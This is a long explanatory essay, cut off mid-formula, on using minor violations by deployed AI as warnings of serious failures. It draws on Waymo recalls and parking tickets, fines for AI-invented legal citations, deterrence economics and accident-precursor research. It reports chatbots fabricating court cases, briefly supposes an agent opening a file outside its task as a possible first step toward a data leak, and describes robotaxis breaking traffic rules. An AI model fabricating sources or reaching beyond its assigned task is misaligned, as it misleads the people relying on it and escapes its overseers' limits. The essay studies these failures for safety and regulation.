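# Low-severity violations as early warning signals for deployed AI

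## Minor violations, near misses and serious incidents

AI systems in public use break many minor rules. For example, a driverless taxi stops where stopping is illegal, a chatbot invents a court case, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) opens a file its task did not require. Most of these violations hurt nobody. A public authority or a company can deal with each one separately, or it can collect them and look for a pattern that points to a fault in the system. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long studied small failures this way in the hope of preventing large ones, but the practice is new for AI. Self-driving cars have the fullest public record because they break traffic law in plain view and because a manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration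 (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

### The terms

A low-severity violation breaks a rule or exceeds the limits set for a system, but causes little or no harm by itself. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or chance. A serious incident is an event that meets a law's threshold for mandatory reporting, usually because serious harm occurred. A precursor is a minor event that shares a cause or an early step with a possible serious one.

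The categories overlap, because "violation" depends on whether an event broke a rule and "near miss" on how close it came to causing harm. A car can park illegally without endangering anyone, or come within a hand's breadth of a cyclist without breaking any law. Near misses and precursors differ mainly in how close events came to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) loosely describes precursors as the "building blocks" of accidents. The academy's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, in which one more event would have produced the accident.

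Other fields and other writers on AI define these categories differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events that caused harm and class near misses as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts "near harm" events as incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) divide the path to harm into four stages: a hazard inside the system, a situation that exposes the outside world to that hazard, then a near miss or a harm event.

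Aviation's terminology is the most confusing because a "serious incident" there is a near miss, whereas AI law mostly uses the term for harm that has already happened. *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025), a review by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, quotes the international definition, under which an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result".

Four examples show how the terms apply to AI.

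| Event | Rule or limit broken | What stood between the event and serious harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi parks illegally | Parking rule | Several further events, such as a fire engine needing the space | Low-severity violation |
| A car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | Traffic law that protects children | No child stepped out, or the car would have braked in time | Low-severity violation and near miss |
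| A lawyer finds an AI-invented citation before filing | The lawyer's instruction to cite real cases | The lawyer's check | Low-severity violation, and a near miss if much hung on the citation |
| An AI agent opens a file outside its task | The limits of the assignment | Depends on the file and on what the agent could do next | Low-severity violation, possibly a precursor |

Driving past a stopped school bus is hard to classify. "Low-severity" may describe the outcome, but legislators forbid the manoeuvre because of the harm it could cause. If a child was waiting at the kerb, it is hard to deny that the event was a near miss, but if nobody was in sight, it is arguably better described as a precursor, because the car did something dangerous when there was no one to endanger. The underlying fault may be the same in both cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes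 one such fault, which made robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drive on too early after stopping for school buses.

Opening the file is hard to classify for a different reason. The agent may have opened it for no particular purpose or as the first step of a data leak, and the act looks the same in both cases. An investigator would want to know what the file held, whether the agent could have sent it anywhere, and whether a person had to approve the next step.

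Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents could also add up to a serious one, so they worded their definition to cover a "series of events." For example, thirty badly parked robotaxis around a hospital entrance could delay an ambulance, even though one alone would be only a nuisance.

### Outcome and cause

In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its engines at 60% of their maximum thrust. The flight computer had an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C. The aircraft left the ground at the very end of the runway, struck a 36-centimetre lamp 29 metres beyond it, climbed very slowly and flew on to Corfu. The lamp was broken but the aircraft was undamaged. The AAIB investigators found that the aircraft avoided a further collision only because the ground past the runway was open and level, and that an engine failure at the wrong moment could have been catastrophic.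 They also found that the computer could not alert a crew to a wrong temperature, so other crews could have made the same mistake.

Conversely, if a drunk driver hits the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and badly injures a passenger, the crash may reveal nothing about the robotaxi's software. An authority that ranks events by injury alone would study this crash and ignore the Belfast take-off.

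Between mid-2003 and mid-2023, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) fully investigated 279 incidents and serious incidents and 126 accidents in commercial aviation and emergency-service flying. Safety recommendations came from 116 of the incident investigations (42%) and 65 of the accident investigations (52%), so incidents accounted for nearly two thirds of the investigations that led to recommendations. This is good evidence for studying near misses, but weaker evidence for studying every minor violation, because the investigators chose which incidents to pursue and presumably chose alarming ones.

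The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) turns this distinction into a scoring system for aviation. An assessor rates an event by the worst accident that was likely and how close the event came to it, regardless of the actual outcome. The worst likely accident gets a letter, from E for one with non-fatal injuries up to X for one that could kill more than a hundred people. An A means there was no likelihood of an accident. To rate closeness, the assessor looks at eight kinds of barrier, each with a weight, such as 5 for sound aircraft design, 3 for warning systems and 1 for a late recovery by the crew. Failed barriers count as zero. The assessor adds the weights of the barrier that stopped the event and those still in place behind it, then converts the total, which can run from 0 to 18, into a score from 0 to 9, where a low score means little protection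 was left.

When two full airliners miss each other because one pilot swerves at the last moment, the near collision is rated a hundred times higher than an actual accident whose worst likely result was minor injury. Late recovery has a weight of 1, and so does the only barrier behind it, a category that includes luck. The total of 2 converts to a score of 1, so the near collision is an X1, with a numerical value of 100,000. The accident is an E0, with a value of 1,000.

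Investigators at the AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident authority, apply a similar test in words. They group events in which only "providence" prevented an accident with those in which few or no defences remained. Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calculate a probability instead. They rank events at power plants by the chance of damage to the reactor core given that the event occurred, or by how much the event raised that chance.

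There is no agreed table of barriers for a chatbot, and no reliable estimate of the probability that an opened file leads to a leak. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible for new technologies, or for those without quantitative risk analysis. The two questions still help. If a model invents a citation, the worst credible result is far more serious in a draft legal appeal than in a student's practice essay. Similarly, an agent that opens a payroll file in a sealed test environment has more barriers between it and a leak than one that opens the file with a working email account and no one watching.

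### One fault in every copy

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), there were no injuries and little damage, and the cause was a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The first collision alone could have passed for a fluke, since the scene was so odd. The second suggested that any Waymo car that met the truck would probably make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's mistake would have revealed something about only that driver.

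A small failure by an AI system is stronger evidence of a wider problem than the same failure by a person, because thousands of copies run the same software and a fault seen in one is likely to be present in the rest. A recall for a badly made mechanical part may concern a flaw that only some of the recalled cars have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) estimates that the defect is present in all 1,212 recalled Waymo vehicles, which had an older version of the driving software. The same error can also turn up far from where it first appeared. In June 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter closed freeway construction zones. Waymo had found at least 13 such entries, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction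 zones* (2026).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of a model counts as one incident or many. The answer probably depends on the purpose of the count. When thirteen violations share a cause, someone who issues fines has thirteen offences to charge for, while an engineer may have a single fault to repair and thirteen cases from which to learn when it occurs.

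The argument also applies to chatbots and agents, though less strongly. Two customers may use the same language model with different instructions, tools and permissions, and the model may answer the same question differently at different times. One invented citation therefore shows that the model can invent citations, but not how often or for which customers. Wei and Heim add that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than security holes, which developers can often patch.

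When a fix exists, it can reach every copy at once. Waymo began to update its fleet nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished in about a month. Quick fixes also make the incident record harder to interpret, because each update changes the system being studied. A thousand reports about an earlier version may be little help in judging the one now on the road. A drop in reports may mean that the company fixed the problem, or only that it withdrew the system from the place where it failed.

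Old reports can still warn of later incidents, though. The closed-lane problem reported in the spring recurred after Waymo's June recall, in which the company restricted its cars from highways while it worked on a fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. Waymo says none involved a collision or an injury. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over these incidents, and on the same day recalled the fleet for a second fault, a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. It had repaired one of the two faults by software update before it filed the recall papers, but the other still had no full remedy.

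### Charging for a violation and learning from it

Those eleven entries could have ended as eleven traffic fines. Fines are useful because they require only proof that the system broke a rule, not an explanation of why. A fine can follow a single event, gives the operator a reason to avoid another violation, and holds the company to the same rules as everyone else on the road. But the amount usually depends on the offence, not the fault that caused it, and once the operator has paid, nobody has to check whether four thousand other cars would do the same.

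US regulators treated violations as information in November 2026, when they opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This approach can find a fault before it injures anyone, but it is slower, needs many honest and detailed reports, and does not by itself penalize a careless operator.

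Accountability and safety learning can conflict. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both aims, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest running separate systems side by side. Aviation has a version of this. International rules require the investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes, while regulators keep their power to punish.

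Penalties conflict most with reporting when only the operator can see the event. A police officer who reports a robotaxi violation doesn't have to pay the fine, so the city can fine the operator and engineers can still learn from the report. Outside observers like this rarely see chatbots and agents fail. The evidence is usually in the company's logs or with a user who may not notice the error, so a heavy penalty for each admitted mistake could leave the authority with very few reports.

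Using violations as information takes six steps. Someone has to set a threshold for what to report, collect the reports, count them against exposure (the miles, trips, conversations or tasks in which a failure could have occurred), decide whether the pattern calls for action, act, and verify that the fault is gone. A mistake in an early step makes the later steps unreliable. For example, if operators report half of their failures one year and a quarter the next, the count will fall by half even if nothing has been repaired.

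## When a fine becomes a routine cost

A fine deters an operator only if it makes breaking the rule unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

An authority can change two things in this model: the probability p that an offender has to pay, and the size F of the fine. The expected penalty is p × F. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, a violation that brings a gain G pays when

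G > p × F

If one offender in ten pays a $200 fine, the expected penalty is $20. That will stop somebody who gains $15 from the offence, but not somebody who gains $30.

Doubling the probability of punishment (p) has the same effect as doubling the fine (F) only on people who are indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment, while people who dislike it respond more to the size. A company that gets thousands of tickets a year faces little risk, because good and bad luck average out and the annual bill becomes predictable. The expected penalty is therefore almost the only thing about the fines that matters to it financially.

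### San Francisco's parking tickets

San Francisco ticketed Waymo's cars 589 times in 2024, totaling $65,065, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*. City data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. These 8,309 tickets cost the company $957,008, or about $115 each.

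Nobody has published the share of illegal stops that end in a ticket. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one in 20. The expected penalty is then $5.75 a stop, and the 8,309 tickets represent about 166,000 illegal stops. If an illegal stop is worth $10 to the company, perhaps because the car reaches its next passenger sooner, the company gains more from the stop than it expects to lose in fines. Officers would have to ticket about 9% of such stops to cancel the gain.

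The company, not the robotaxi, makes the choice that Becker's model describes when it decides how much to spend on finding legal places to stop. Unlike a human driver, who decides at each stop, a fleet operator decides once for thousands of stops. Waymo has said that its cars sometimes wait briefly in an illegal zone between customers, or use a commercial loading zone to drop someone off, as Gizmodo reported. At the 2026 pace, a software change that eliminated every San Francisco ticket would save Waymo about $870,000 a year in fines. A change that cost more than that would take over a year to pay for itself on fines alone.

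Waymo says it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city's programme for fleets and keeps learning from every mile, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted by Electrek, thinks "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo."

The totals don't settle who is right, because the fleet was growing quickly. In *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, a post hostile to Waymo, Ottenheimer (2026) calculates that tickets per car rose from 5.2 in 2025 to an annual rate of 6.3 in 2026, and that the fines come to about $2 per car per day. The arithmetic is roughly right, although the fleet figures cover the whole Bay Area and the tickets only San Francisco. The increase is weak evidence that Waymo isn't learning from the tickets, because each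 car may have made more trips, Waymo began serving the airport in January 2026, and parking officers may have learned where to look. Still, a few addresses account for a large share of the tickets, and Waymo could presumably have programmed its cars to avoid them.

### The day-care experiment

A fine can also fail by changing what people think the rule means. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week five, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four, the control group, had no fine. The six centres added the fines to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and stopped fining parents, without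 explanation, at the start of week 17.

The number of late parents went up. These are the average late collections per centre per week, worked out from the published figures.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the result to what the parents learned from the fine. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested to parents that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They tested this over several weeks, found that it was true, and still believed it after the fine ended.

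"A Fine Is a Price" accepts that not every fine would work this way, and that a very large one would probably have kept all the parents punctual. Living Economics, an educational website, says this fine looked like a price because it was the same however late the parent came, it appeared on the ordinary monthly bill, and hardly anyone else knew who had paid it. Later survey experiments did not reproduce the effect. Online respondents who imagined themselves in the day-care setting, or filling in a tax return, said they would break the rule less once there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when it ended. People may behave differently in real situations than they say they would in a survey, but the Haifa result is too isolated to treat as a general law.

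The popular reading of the experiment, that the fine displaced guilt, applies poorly to robotaxis because a company has no guilt to displace. "A Fine Is a Price" gives an explanation that applies better, which is that a fine can show people how mild the penalty is. An operator with hundreds of illegal stops may worry about its permit. If the city responds to the next several thousand with only $115 tickets, the operator learns that the penalty for illegal parking is a $115 ticket.

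### Delivery companies in New York

Operators of human-driven fleets treated fines as a routine cost long before robotaxi operators did. In the mid-2000s, New York City set up its Stipulated Fine Program for companies that make deliveries and service calls. Companies that joined gave up the right to contest parking tickets and in return paid a preset amount for each type of violation, often well below the standard fine. This spared the city many hearings and the companies the work of preparing for them.

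In Becker's terms, the city lowered F and left p unchanged, which makes an illegal stop cheaper. The effective reduction was probably smaller than the discount, since companies that contested their tickets had often won reductions or dismissals anyway. For anyone who wants to learn from violations, the larger loss is that a bulk settlement doesn't require anyone to look at what happened at the kerb, as a hearing did.

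The delivery companies also had an excuse that robotaxi operators share. On a street with no legal space, a van with a parcel to deliver will stop illegally whoever is driving, and the remedy may be a loading bay rather than a better driver. Waymo can check more easily whether this was the cause, because its cars record where they stopped and what their sensors detected, while a delivery company in 2005 mostly had the ticket and the driver's memory.

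### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have also tried fining lawyers for AI errors in their filings. In June 2023 a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a brief cited court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists decisions about such filings, with the sanction and any monetary penalty. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

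The sums are mostly modest. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes 19 American orders against lawyers in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The penalties paid to the court in those orders start at $2,000. Vaquill also counted 158 entries in the wider database in which an American lawyer faced a monetary award, with a median of $3,000. A Delaware magistrate judge recently fined two lawyers the same amount, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

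A few awards are far larger. A New York lawyer must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The largest award in Vaquill's count is $110,204, in Oregon. Most of that was the other side's legal fees, but $15,500 came from set rates of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation.

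Sanctions have not always prevented repeat violations. A Colorado federal court fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, then another $5,000 in May 2026 for a new mis-citation. In 2025 an Alabama federal court called reprimands and modest fines insufficient and disqualified three lawyers from the case. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate."

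Since then, new cases have become less frequent. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the cases as still growing, with 2,203 listed, 1,264 of them from 2026. The two accounts are compatible because the total rises even when fewer cases are added each month. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds decisions he missed.

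It is hard to credit the fines for this. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The evidence on models is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* cites tests in which invented citations did not decline steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Tools that look up cases may have helped more than the models. Courts were also imposing harsher sanctions over the same period, so the quarterly counts do not show how much of the change came from sanctions and how much from better AI.

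Part of the apparent fall may also be due to errors becoming harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the sentence citing it.

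The lawyer pays the fine for an invented citation, and the model's developer pays nothing. This is defensible, because the lawyer signed the filing and had a duty to check it. But it also means that the sanctions reveal little about the AI systems. Vaquill found that the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. A researcher could not use these records to find out which model invents the most citations.

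### Where deterrence breaks down

Most penalties for minor violations are weak mainly because violators are unlikely to have to pay. A parking officer sees a small fraction of a city's kerbs. A false quotation goes unpunished unless an opponent or a judge checks it, and an AI agent's violation may appear only in its developer's logs. An authority could in theory compensate with a larger fine. If a violation does $50 of harm and one in a thousand is detected, a fine of $50,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. But few judges would impose $50,000 for $50 of harm, and Becker noted that courts may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe.

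Fines are also tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that pay them, but this matters less than people tend to assume. In Becker's model, rich and poor companies alike compare the gain from an illegal stop with its expected cost. A rich company that can save $870,000 with a $100,000 repair should make the repair, but somebody has to notice the opportunity. When a company is raising billions and opening in new cities, a parking bill of that size may never reach anyone with the authority to assign engineers to it.

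A fine can become a routine cost even if the total is large enough to matter, because the people who pay a ticket and the people who could prevent the next one usually work in different departments. If an accounts clerk pays the fine and doesn't forward the time, place and type of violation, the company's software stays the same. There is no public evidence that Waymo works this way, and its statements about learning suggest that it doesn't. Still, a driverless car lacks the simplest safeguard, a driver who finds the ticket on the windscreen and can park elsewhere next time. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that somebody filmed a Waymo car travelling through San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on the windscreen.

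The absence of a driver also causes a legal problem. A parking ticket attaches to the vehicle, so an officer in Austin, Texas, can write one for a robotaxi as easily as for any other car. But for most moving violations, such as running a red light, police normally charge the driver. According to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles*, when there is no driver, an Austin officer completes a sworn affidavit and submits it to the municipal court, which must then determine which company representative to summon. A police lieutenant told the city council that ticketing a human driver takes a few minutes. By the time of the article, Austin's police had issued six such citations to driverless cars.

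The violations most likely to injure someone take the most work to charge, which gets the incentives backwards. California now lets police send a notice to the manufacturer, but the notice carries no fine. Even Austin's parking record is less clear than it should be. Axios obtained a count of 20 parking citations for Waymo from November 2024 to the end of May, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reported in late July that the company had 64 fines for tow-away zones alone and owed $9,325 in all for parking.

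### Maximum penalties in AI laws

The new AI laws allow much larger fines than a parking authority does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For practices the act bans outright, such as social scoring, the limit is €35 million or 7%.

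Both American laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of business. The leading developers are far above it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, they take in $1 million roughly every five minutes, whereas 3% of their combined revenue would be $3 billion.

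These are maximum penalties. With a 1% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty for two companies this size would be $10,000 under the California law and $30 million under the European one. A short legal memo on whether to comply would cost more than $10,000, while an expected penalty of $30 million would justify hiring many people to prevent the violation.

The American penalties mainly concern a developer's failure to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident. The European rules for general-purpose models concern documentation, risk assessment and cooperation with the regulator. A developer does not face any of these fines just because a chatbot invents a citation or an agent opens the wrong file. Most low-severity violations by chatbots and agents therefore currently carry no fine that a developer could treat as a routine cost, although the user may have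 to pay one.

### When paying is good enough

Economists accept that some people will pay a fine and carry on. Becker wanted to minimize the total loss to society, which includes both the harm offenders do and the cost of catching them. If officers caught every offender, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching and convicting the person responsible. Anyone who gained more than that would commit the offence and pay, and society would be better off. Becker answered the complaint that this puts offences up for sale by arguing that every punishment is a price, including a prison term, whose price is in months.

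Illegal stopping is a good candidate for a routine charge. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a loading bay for forty seconds so that a passenger with a broken leg can get out at her own door. The harm is small, it ends when the car leaves, and a city could estimate it from the delay to other vehicles. If the software always obeyed a ban on such stops, it might drop her two streets away. Charging the company for using the kerb would probably serve everyone better than trying to eliminate these stops.

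However, the fine has to be the right size, and the San Francisco calculation shows how easily it can be wrong. If one illegal stop in 20 gets a ticket, a $115 fine covers the harm only when the average stop does $5.75 of harm or less to other people. A car that holds up a full bus for two minutes may well do more. If the average harm were $30, the fine would have to be $600. The money also goes to the city rather than to the people on the bus, so they are compensated indirectly at best, though Becker counted compensation among the advantages of fines.

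Pricing makes much less sense for a violation that may be a precursor to something worse. A price based on how a stopped car affected traffic leaves out the chance that the same software will stop in front of a fire station, and nobody can price that risk without first investigating why the car stopped. The same problem arises when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus on an empty street. It does no harm on that occasion, so by Becker's reasoning an efficient price would be close to zero.

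### Fines that change conduct

The strongest evidence that fines can work comes from settings where detection is nearly certain. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler, 2022) used speed-camera records from near Prague to compare drivers just above the speed that triggered a ticket with drivers just below it. Getting a ticket reduced later speeding offences by about a third, and the effect lasted, but a larger fine added little. Becker had cited similar results for serious crime from comparisons of American states by Smigel and Ehrlich. Both the probability and the severity of punishment reduced seven kinds of felony, and probability usually had the larger effect.

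It is easier to make fines certain for robotaxis than for human drivers, because the cars already record their own position. A city could require operators to submit every stop in a bus lane and charge for each one automatically. If every stop were fined, San Francisco's $115 fine would be about twenty times as strong a deterrent as in the one-in-20 example, with no change in the law on amounts. But operators would then be reporting their own offences, which would give them a reason to record less.

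Tying fines to income or revenue has a more mixed record. Finland bases its fines for serious speeding on the driver's income, and Martti Kaila's *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* found that larger fines reduced repeat offences for some months before the effect faded. Becker opposed the principle, arguing that a fine should depend on the harm done and not on who did it. A reasonable reply in the case of AI companies is that revenue roughly indicates how widely people use a system, and therefore how much damage a fault in every copy could do. It is not yet known whether such fines change a developer's conduct, because the European Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

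Escalating penalties are particularly useful for software because they can make fixing a fault cheaper than repeating it. Evidence from the courts gives this limited support. Invented citations became less frequent as sanctions grew, but the tools were changing too, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) criticizes the sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. It also points out that people without a lawyer often do not know that AI can invent cases. Penalties cannot deter those who do not know they are breaking a rule, and people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count.

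A city could charge a robotaxi operator $115 for the first illegal stop at an address, and several times as much for the fiftieth if the operator has had a month to correct the problem. The higher fine would penalize the operator for not fixing a known fault, which is the part of the violation it controls most directly. To apply the higher fine fairly, the city would have to establish that the fifty stops had the same cause, but an ordinary parking ticket doesn't contain enough information for that.

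## Whether small failures foretell serious ones

Working out whether fifty violations share a cause takes time and skilled people. This work improves safety only if people can learn about serious failures from minor ones. Many safety managers have assumed they can since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. From about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused no injury. Safety manuals usually show these numbers as a triangle, with the 300 harmless accidents along the bottom and the major injury at the top.

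### The triangle and its critics

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review objections to Heinrich's work, including that nobody can confirm or refute his ratio because his data are no longer available. Taxis and colleagues looked for a fixed ratio among medication errors and found none, though researchers in other fields have reported fairly steady proportions. The trade magazine ISHN noted that nobody had validated Heinrich's specific numbers, and that sceptics thought US labour statistics did not fit them.

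The other objection is to managers' inference from the triangle that halving minor accidents would halve major ones. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued that fatal accidents often happen without any warning from minor ones. Even if the ratio is accurate, reducing minor accidents may not prevent major ones. Suppose a factory has 300 harmless accidents a year, of which 290 are slips and dropped tools and 10 are loads falling from a crane. Better floors and tool belts eliminate 145 of the slips and dropped tools. The total falls by almost half, but the crane is as likely to kill somebody as before.

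Whether minor and major accidents have the same causes seems to depend on the industry and on how researchers classify causes. Yorio and Moore cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes, and a study of British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf that found consistent ones.

### Evidence from mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether small failures foretell serious ones at 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. For each mine and year, they counted the incidents that mines must report by law, grouped by severity, and checked whether anyone died there the following year. The records contained 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

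The table shows how much one extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the next year. A value of 1 means no change. Because deaths are rare, a 10% rise in the odds is nearly the same as a 10% rise in the probability.

| Incident | Number reported | Effect on its own | Effect after allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
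| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (no detectable effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (no detectable effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the effect in the third column is due to mine size. A large mine has more sprained wrists and more deaths than a small one because more people work there. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for size, the roughly 147,000 ordinary injuries did not detectably help predict deaths, but the 22,140 events that hurt nobody still helped somewhat.

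Per hour worked, reported harmless events were nearly seven times as frequent at mines that had a death the following year as at mines that did not, while injuries with lost workdays were only about twice as frequent. This makes sense because mines don't have to report every harmless event, such as a stumble, but only dangerous kinds listed in law, such as an explosion, an unplanned roof fall, or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. About three quarters of the harmless events reported were falls of the roof or the rock face, and a roof fall that hits nobody may differ from one that kills a miner only in where the miner was standing.

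Part of the difference may reflect the type of mine. The analysis adjusted for hours worked but not for what each mine produced, and nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, which rarely have a roof that could fall.

When Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries by lost workdays instead, the results looked more like a triangle. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 workdays in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year that mines with no lost workdays had. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days were no different from mines that lost none. So the triangle's shape depends partly on how the researcher defines the categories, and Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio.

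They conclude that a mine with fewer minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, but by an "unknown proportion". Even this goes slightly beyond the data, which show where deaths occurred but not what happened when a mine tried to reduce minor incidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same government databases, also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine a year later, with significant caveats.

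### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

A study that follows a hundred drivers for a year records very few crashes, so road-safety researchers want to know whether near-crashes can be used as a substitute for them. In the 100-Car study, researchers recorded everyday driving with cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used these recordings to test the idea in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. Factors that often contributed to near-crashes also tended to contribute to crashes, so adding near-crashes to the crash data helped to identify dangerous factors. But estimates of each factor's danger from the combined data were consistently too low.

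A likely reason is that some causes of near-crashes also make a crash harder to avoid. An alert driver who misjudges a gap can still swerve, but a driver looking at a phone often can't, so a larger share of phone users' mistakes end in crashes rather than near-crashes. Studying only near-crashes would therefore understate the danger of phones.

*Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* models the chance that a dangerous event ends in a crash as varying with the circumstances, instead of assuming a fixed ratio. Its predictions were reasonably close to the observed crash frequencies, but the sample was only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* found near-crashes useful for modelling events of high and moderate severity, so the mildest events lack the same support.

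### A shared cause and a chance of escalation

A minor event helps to predict a serious one only if the two share a cause or the minor event is an early step towards the serious one. The results from mines and cars fit this condition. Roof falls meet it, but sprained wrists mostly do not. The close passes between helicopters and airliners near Washington that preceded the January 2025 collision there also met it.

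A minor failure helps predict a serious one only if the two share a cause. A chatbot that invents a court case may well invent a drug dose, because in both cases it produces plausible text without a source. But the invented case is very little evidence of whether the chatbot would leak a password.

If the condition holds, the expected number of serious events follows from a short formula:

serious events per year = minor events per year × q

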